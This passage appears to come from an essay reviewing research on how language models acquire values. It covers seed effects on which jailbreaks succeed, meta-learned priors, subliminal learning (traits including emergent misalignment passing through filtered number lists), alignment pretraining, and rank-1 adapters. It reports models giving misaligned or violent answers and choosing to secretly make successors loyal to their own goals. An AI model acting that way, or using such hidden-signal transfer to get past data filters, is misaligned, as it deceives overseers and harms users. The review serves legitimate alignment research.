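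A preference for simple functions could affect which values a network learns, though it isn't itself a value. Suppose in every training example, the truthful answer is also the one the user wants to hear. "Tell the truth" and "please the user" then fit the data equally well, and the network may learn whichever is simpler for it to represent. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a network might learn a simple but wrong rule even when the right one fits the data better, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions.

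Researchers can't yet identify such biases from the code. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers have no precise way to describe how architectures differ in bias, and choose between architectures largely by trial and error.

### The same data, a different run

The smallest change an experimenter can make is to the random seed. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2020 that language models differing only in their seed can generalise differently to unfamiliar kinds of data.

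Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked for the same effect in safety behaviour. They started from 75 models with a billion weights each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, using three different seeds for each collection. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in two different orders, for a total of 150 versions. They recorded how often each version complied with each of about 3,200 harmful requests written to get around safety training, and compared the versions request by request.

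| What two models share | Correlation between their compliance rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which requests a model refuses therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the text. The text has more influence on the overall refusal rate, where it accounted for about half of the variation, although that estimate is imprecise.

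The seed determines the random initial weights and the order of the text, so either could have carried a prior. Neither had a detectable effect. Models that shared only their initial weights correlated at 0.822, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and the same order. These models correlated with each other and with the originals at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same text. Tiny differences in how the chips carried out the arithmetic were apparently enough to make the runs diverge.

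This is good evidence against treating random initial weights as genes, which they already resembled poorly in the comparison of candidates. Models from the same pretraining run refused nearly the same requests, so pretrained weights did behave like an inheritance. Chang and colleagues call such models identical twins. The differences between runs are more like the differences that chance in development produces between genetically identical animals.

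The models were small and refusal is only one kind of behaviour, but work on other behaviour suggests the same conclusion. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate the effects of the seed, pretraining and fine-tuning on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. According to Chang and colleagues, these biases depend more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Chance in fine-tuning can also affect behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds and in some cases found substantial differences in how harmful the answers were, though some of the variation came from randomness in generating the answers.

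### Choosing the initial weights

Engineers can also choose initial weights on purpose. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this for artificial languages. Each language was a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their method has three steps:

1. Define a probability distribution over languages that favours those with short definitions. This is the prior.
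2. Draw many languages from it.
3. For each language, train a copy of the network on some of its strings and test the copy on others. Then adjust the original network's initial weights so that a new copy would have learned the language better.

The third step, meta-learning, uses gradient descent in both an inner loop and an outer loop around it. After this step, the network learned 56 new languages from nearly as few examples as a program with the prior written into it. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many. Because the two networks had the same architecture and learning procedure, the difference could only come from their initial weights.

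Well-chosen initial weights can make up for differences in architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, meta-trained 430 networks of four common architectures. One task was to learn a rule such as "small and striped" from five labelled objects. Starting from random weights, the networks reached 64% to 73% accuracy, depending on the architecture and the input format. With meta-learned weights, they all reached 82% to 86% after a single learning step. But every architecture failed on problems very different from those used in meta-training.

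A comparable experiment on values would train several architectures on the same text and compare the resulting models' preferences. It could also vary the learning rule to test Pope's guess that replacing Adam with LION would barely affect how nice a model is. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* cites evidence that the learning rule can change the kind of solution a network finds, but networks that solve a task differently may still have the same values.

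### Is it really a prior?

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the method gives a network a prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution over all the hypotheses a learner might adopt, and it affects the result for as long as learning continues. In rough form, the learner minimises

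misfit to the data − log(prior probability of the hypothesis).

Meta-learning leaves out the second term. It gives the network a good starting point, after which training minimises only the misfit.

The difference appears with longer training. McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks for only 6 to 15 passes through the small datasets that the critics examined. When Well and colleagues trained them for longer, the networks increasingly memorised the training strings and got worse at predicting new ones. The scores also overstated what the networks had learned, because the test covered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one language, every string consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, a network could correctly predict where the string should end only for up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, which works for any number.

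*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) proposes another explanation for the fast learning, that the initial weights contain useful circuits, such as counters, which later training can find and reuse. On this account, the network inherits these circuits instead of a preference for simple rules.

Engineers could try to build a value such as honesty into initial weights in the same way. They could invent thousands of small games in which a player knows a hidden number and has to report it, with different rewards for lying in each game. They would train copies of a network on a few honest reports from one part of a game, test whether the copies also report honestly in the rest, and adjust the initial weights accordingly. This would probably work within the games.

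It is much less likely to make a language model honest. In the games, honesty means only that two numbers match, because a network with no knowledge of the world can't represent much more, which is the address problem. The network would also have to generalise far beyond its meta-training, which Bencomo and colleagues' networks failed to do. Finally, the prior would have to survive pretraining on trillions of tokens, but the language networks began to lose theirs after a few dozen passes through at most 100 strings.

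A brain's inborn rewards are closer to the second term in the formula, because they keep acting throughout life. An animal that learns to ignore pain in one situation will feel it again in the next. A permanent term in the loss or reward function therefore looks like a more promising way to make a value prior last than a good starting point.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Pretrained weights have a much clearer effect on what a model picks up from its data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) discovered an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and punctuation, and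 fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these.

The student's fine-tuning data contained neither the system prompt nor the word "owl". The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The result was similar for other animals and for trees. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the system prompt did not change in this way.

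Worse traits can also pass through numbers. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave misaligned answers, some calling for violence, to almost 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none, and students of well-behaved teachers gave them less than 1% of the time. Training a student on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems had nearly the same effect, even after a filter had removed every solution that looked suspicious.

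The numbers don't seem to contain a code that any reader could learn to recognise. When the experimenters put the same lists into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the student's preference did not change. The preference also did not pass reliably between different models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that reportedly have the same starting weights.

### Why the starting weights matter

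Cloud and colleagues proved that imitation pulls a student towards its teacher if both start from the same weights. In the simplest case, the network has one output. Let g(x) be the list of slopes that show how much the output for input x changes when each weight changes. If training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d, its output for x changes by about g(x) · d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

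The student still has the old weights, so this is also the gap between the two outputs. When the student reduces the squared gap by gradient descent, its weights change in proportion to

(g(x) · d) × g(x).

To check whether this change goes in the teacher's direction, take its product with d:

(g(x) · d) × (g(x) · d) = (g(x) · d)².

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the input is. If the teacher's change increased its preference for owls, a small enough step in imitating its numbers will increase the student's preference for owls too, except in the unusual case where the product is exactly zero.

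A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Let its score for owls be 2a + b and its output on number tasks be a + 2b, and let both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training on owls moves the teacher to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which gives an owl score of 0.5 and a number output of 0.4. The student is then trained to output 0.4 on number tasks. Gradient descent takes it to a = 0.08 and b = 0.16, which raises its owl score from 0 to 0.32. The student gains most of the teacher's preference for owls because both tasks use the same weights.

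Now suppose the student starts from a = 1 and b = 0. Its number output must fall from 1 to match the teacher's 0.4, and its owl score falls from 2 to 1.52 as a result. The student mostly learns to undo the difference between the two starting points. However, imitating a teacher that had no training on owls would have lowered the score further, to 1.2, so a small trace of the preference can show up in comparison with this control.

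The proof covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests longer training on handwritten digits and attributes the effect to the two directions staying aligned during training.

### Shared training or shared random numbers?

The owl students started from the same pretrained model as their teachers, which already had concepts of owls and numbers. Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment in which teacher and student shared only random starting weights. They gave a small network for handwritten digits some extra outputs with no meaning, and trained the teacher to recognise digits with the ordinary outputs. The student then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It became good at recognising digits although it had never trained on an image of one. A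 student that started from different random weights than its teacher did not.

Random weights can therefore be enough to let a trait pass from teacher to student. The skill with digits came from the teacher's training, but the weights determined whether the student could pick it up from data that looked like noise.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two kinds of sharing in language models. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, each with several pretraining runs. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the control group. The gain is the median increase among the successes, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

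| Teacher and student share | Pythia: successes | Pythia: gain | OLMo: successes | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Sharing the pretrained model strengthened transfer the most in both families. Sharing the initial random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Preferences also passed between models that shared neither, even across the two families, so a common starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary.

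Some of the signal came from how often each teacher used each number, rather than from a hidden pattern in the sequences. When Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

### How much of a value is it?

Subliminal learning also shows that a hyperparameter can change a preference when the data stay the same. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models using adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each block of weights. The students trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, and rank affected their preference in a way that would have been hard to guess from the code. The model named the wolf as its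 favourite animal 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning, and afterwards 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a by-product of adapters, because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned all the weights of a Pythia model. They also found it with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, although that needed a much higher learning rate.

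The preference is also fragile because it depends on how the model is identified, which isn't usually true of people's preferences. The wolf student had trained with a system prompt that identified it as Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Without that prompt, it named the wolf only about 13% of the time.

It isn't clear that the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always favour the animal, so the student may pick up only the concept and mention owls more often. Using a teacher that hated owls would help show whether the student learns the preference or only the concept. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher's numbers can strengthen a different trait more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that likes one colour can make its student favour another. The misaligned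 students are better evidence about values because their answers went well beyond repeating a word.

### Changing the text

Changing the training data but not the code can have a large effect. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of text and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's invented texts, AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved badly.

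Each dilemma in the test had two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The models answered in the role of an AI assistant, though they had not yet been trained as assistants. The third column shows results for dilemmas on topics the invented documents did not cover.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices | On topics not covered |
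|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly survived further training. After all four models had received the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because fine-tuning could target the bad behaviour more easily. Adding the stories about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

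Choosing an option on a questionnaire is easier than behaving well. Chance could also account for some of the smaller differences, because the study's error bars cover different question wordings, not repeated training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that comparing two separately trained models always includes some variation from training itself, which asking more questions can't reveal. Such variation might explain a rise from 45% to 51%, but almost certainly not a fall from 45% to 9%.

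These results suggest that pretraining gives a model a prior over values before fine-tuning begins, and that developers can change this prior by changing the pretraining text. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar question in simpler agents trained in several stages. It also finds that values can persist from one stage to the next, and it tries to predict an agent's values from the sequence of stages alone.

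### Similar preferences in different models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that most leading models cluster near one human value profile. If values depended mainly on chance in training, models from different companies should vary widely. The profile lies at the extreme that people approve of most in public, not at the human average, which the paper attributes to training signals that favour the most positively framed human preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models also make more consistent choices, so that a single ranking of outcomes can describe each model's choices.

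Similar values across models are more likely to come from shared training data than from a common value prior in their code, given how much a 1% change in the text affected the results of Tice and colleagues' experiment. A common prior is possible, since nearly all the models are transformers that learn by similar rules, but they also train on much of the same text, and their developers reward many of the same qualities. An experimenter could test this by training one architecture on text from very different cultures, and different architectures on the same text.

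The similarity may also depend on how researchers test for it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models compared 15 countries on six traits while doing tasks such as writing a news article or a video script. The type of task changed the rankings far more than rewording the questions did. A model with a stable profile on a questionnaire may therefore show different preferences when it does other tasks.

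### Few bits can steer a trained model

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but changing the character of a pretrained model can take very little. A rank-1 adapter is the smallest ordinary kind. It changes a block of weights by

change = s × (a column of numbers) × (a row of numbers),

where s is a fixed scale. A block of 5,000 by 5,000 weights has 25 million entries, but the column and the row have only 10,000 between them. At 16 bits each, they take up 20 kilobytes.

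*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, describes experiments from 2025 that produced the effect with rank-1 adapters. Its own version trains one such adapter on risky financial advice, in a model with 14 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 28 gigabytes, over a million times as much as the adapter in the example. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses far fewer parameters to train reasoning skills, as its title says. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

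A prompt can be nearly as short. The one that made the teacher love owls had 24 words, or perhaps 30 tokens, which is about 500 bits at 17 bits per token. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites research showing that adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity has nearly the same effect as such a prompt, and that the student learns a similar list during fine-tuning.

So little information is enough because the model already has the concepts. 26 bytes are too few to describe malice, but a model trained on millions of stories has already learned how malicious people talk and what they want. If a model can play a thousand characters, picking one takes about ten bits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that the fine-tuning makes use of characters the model had already learned to represent.

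A genome has plenty of room for 20 kilobytes of instructions, but the address problem remains. Gradient descent fits an adapter to one particular model after its concepts have formed, and the same adapter would probably do nothing useful in a model from another pretraining run. Genes have to act before the concepts exist, so they would need something like Byrnes's predictors.
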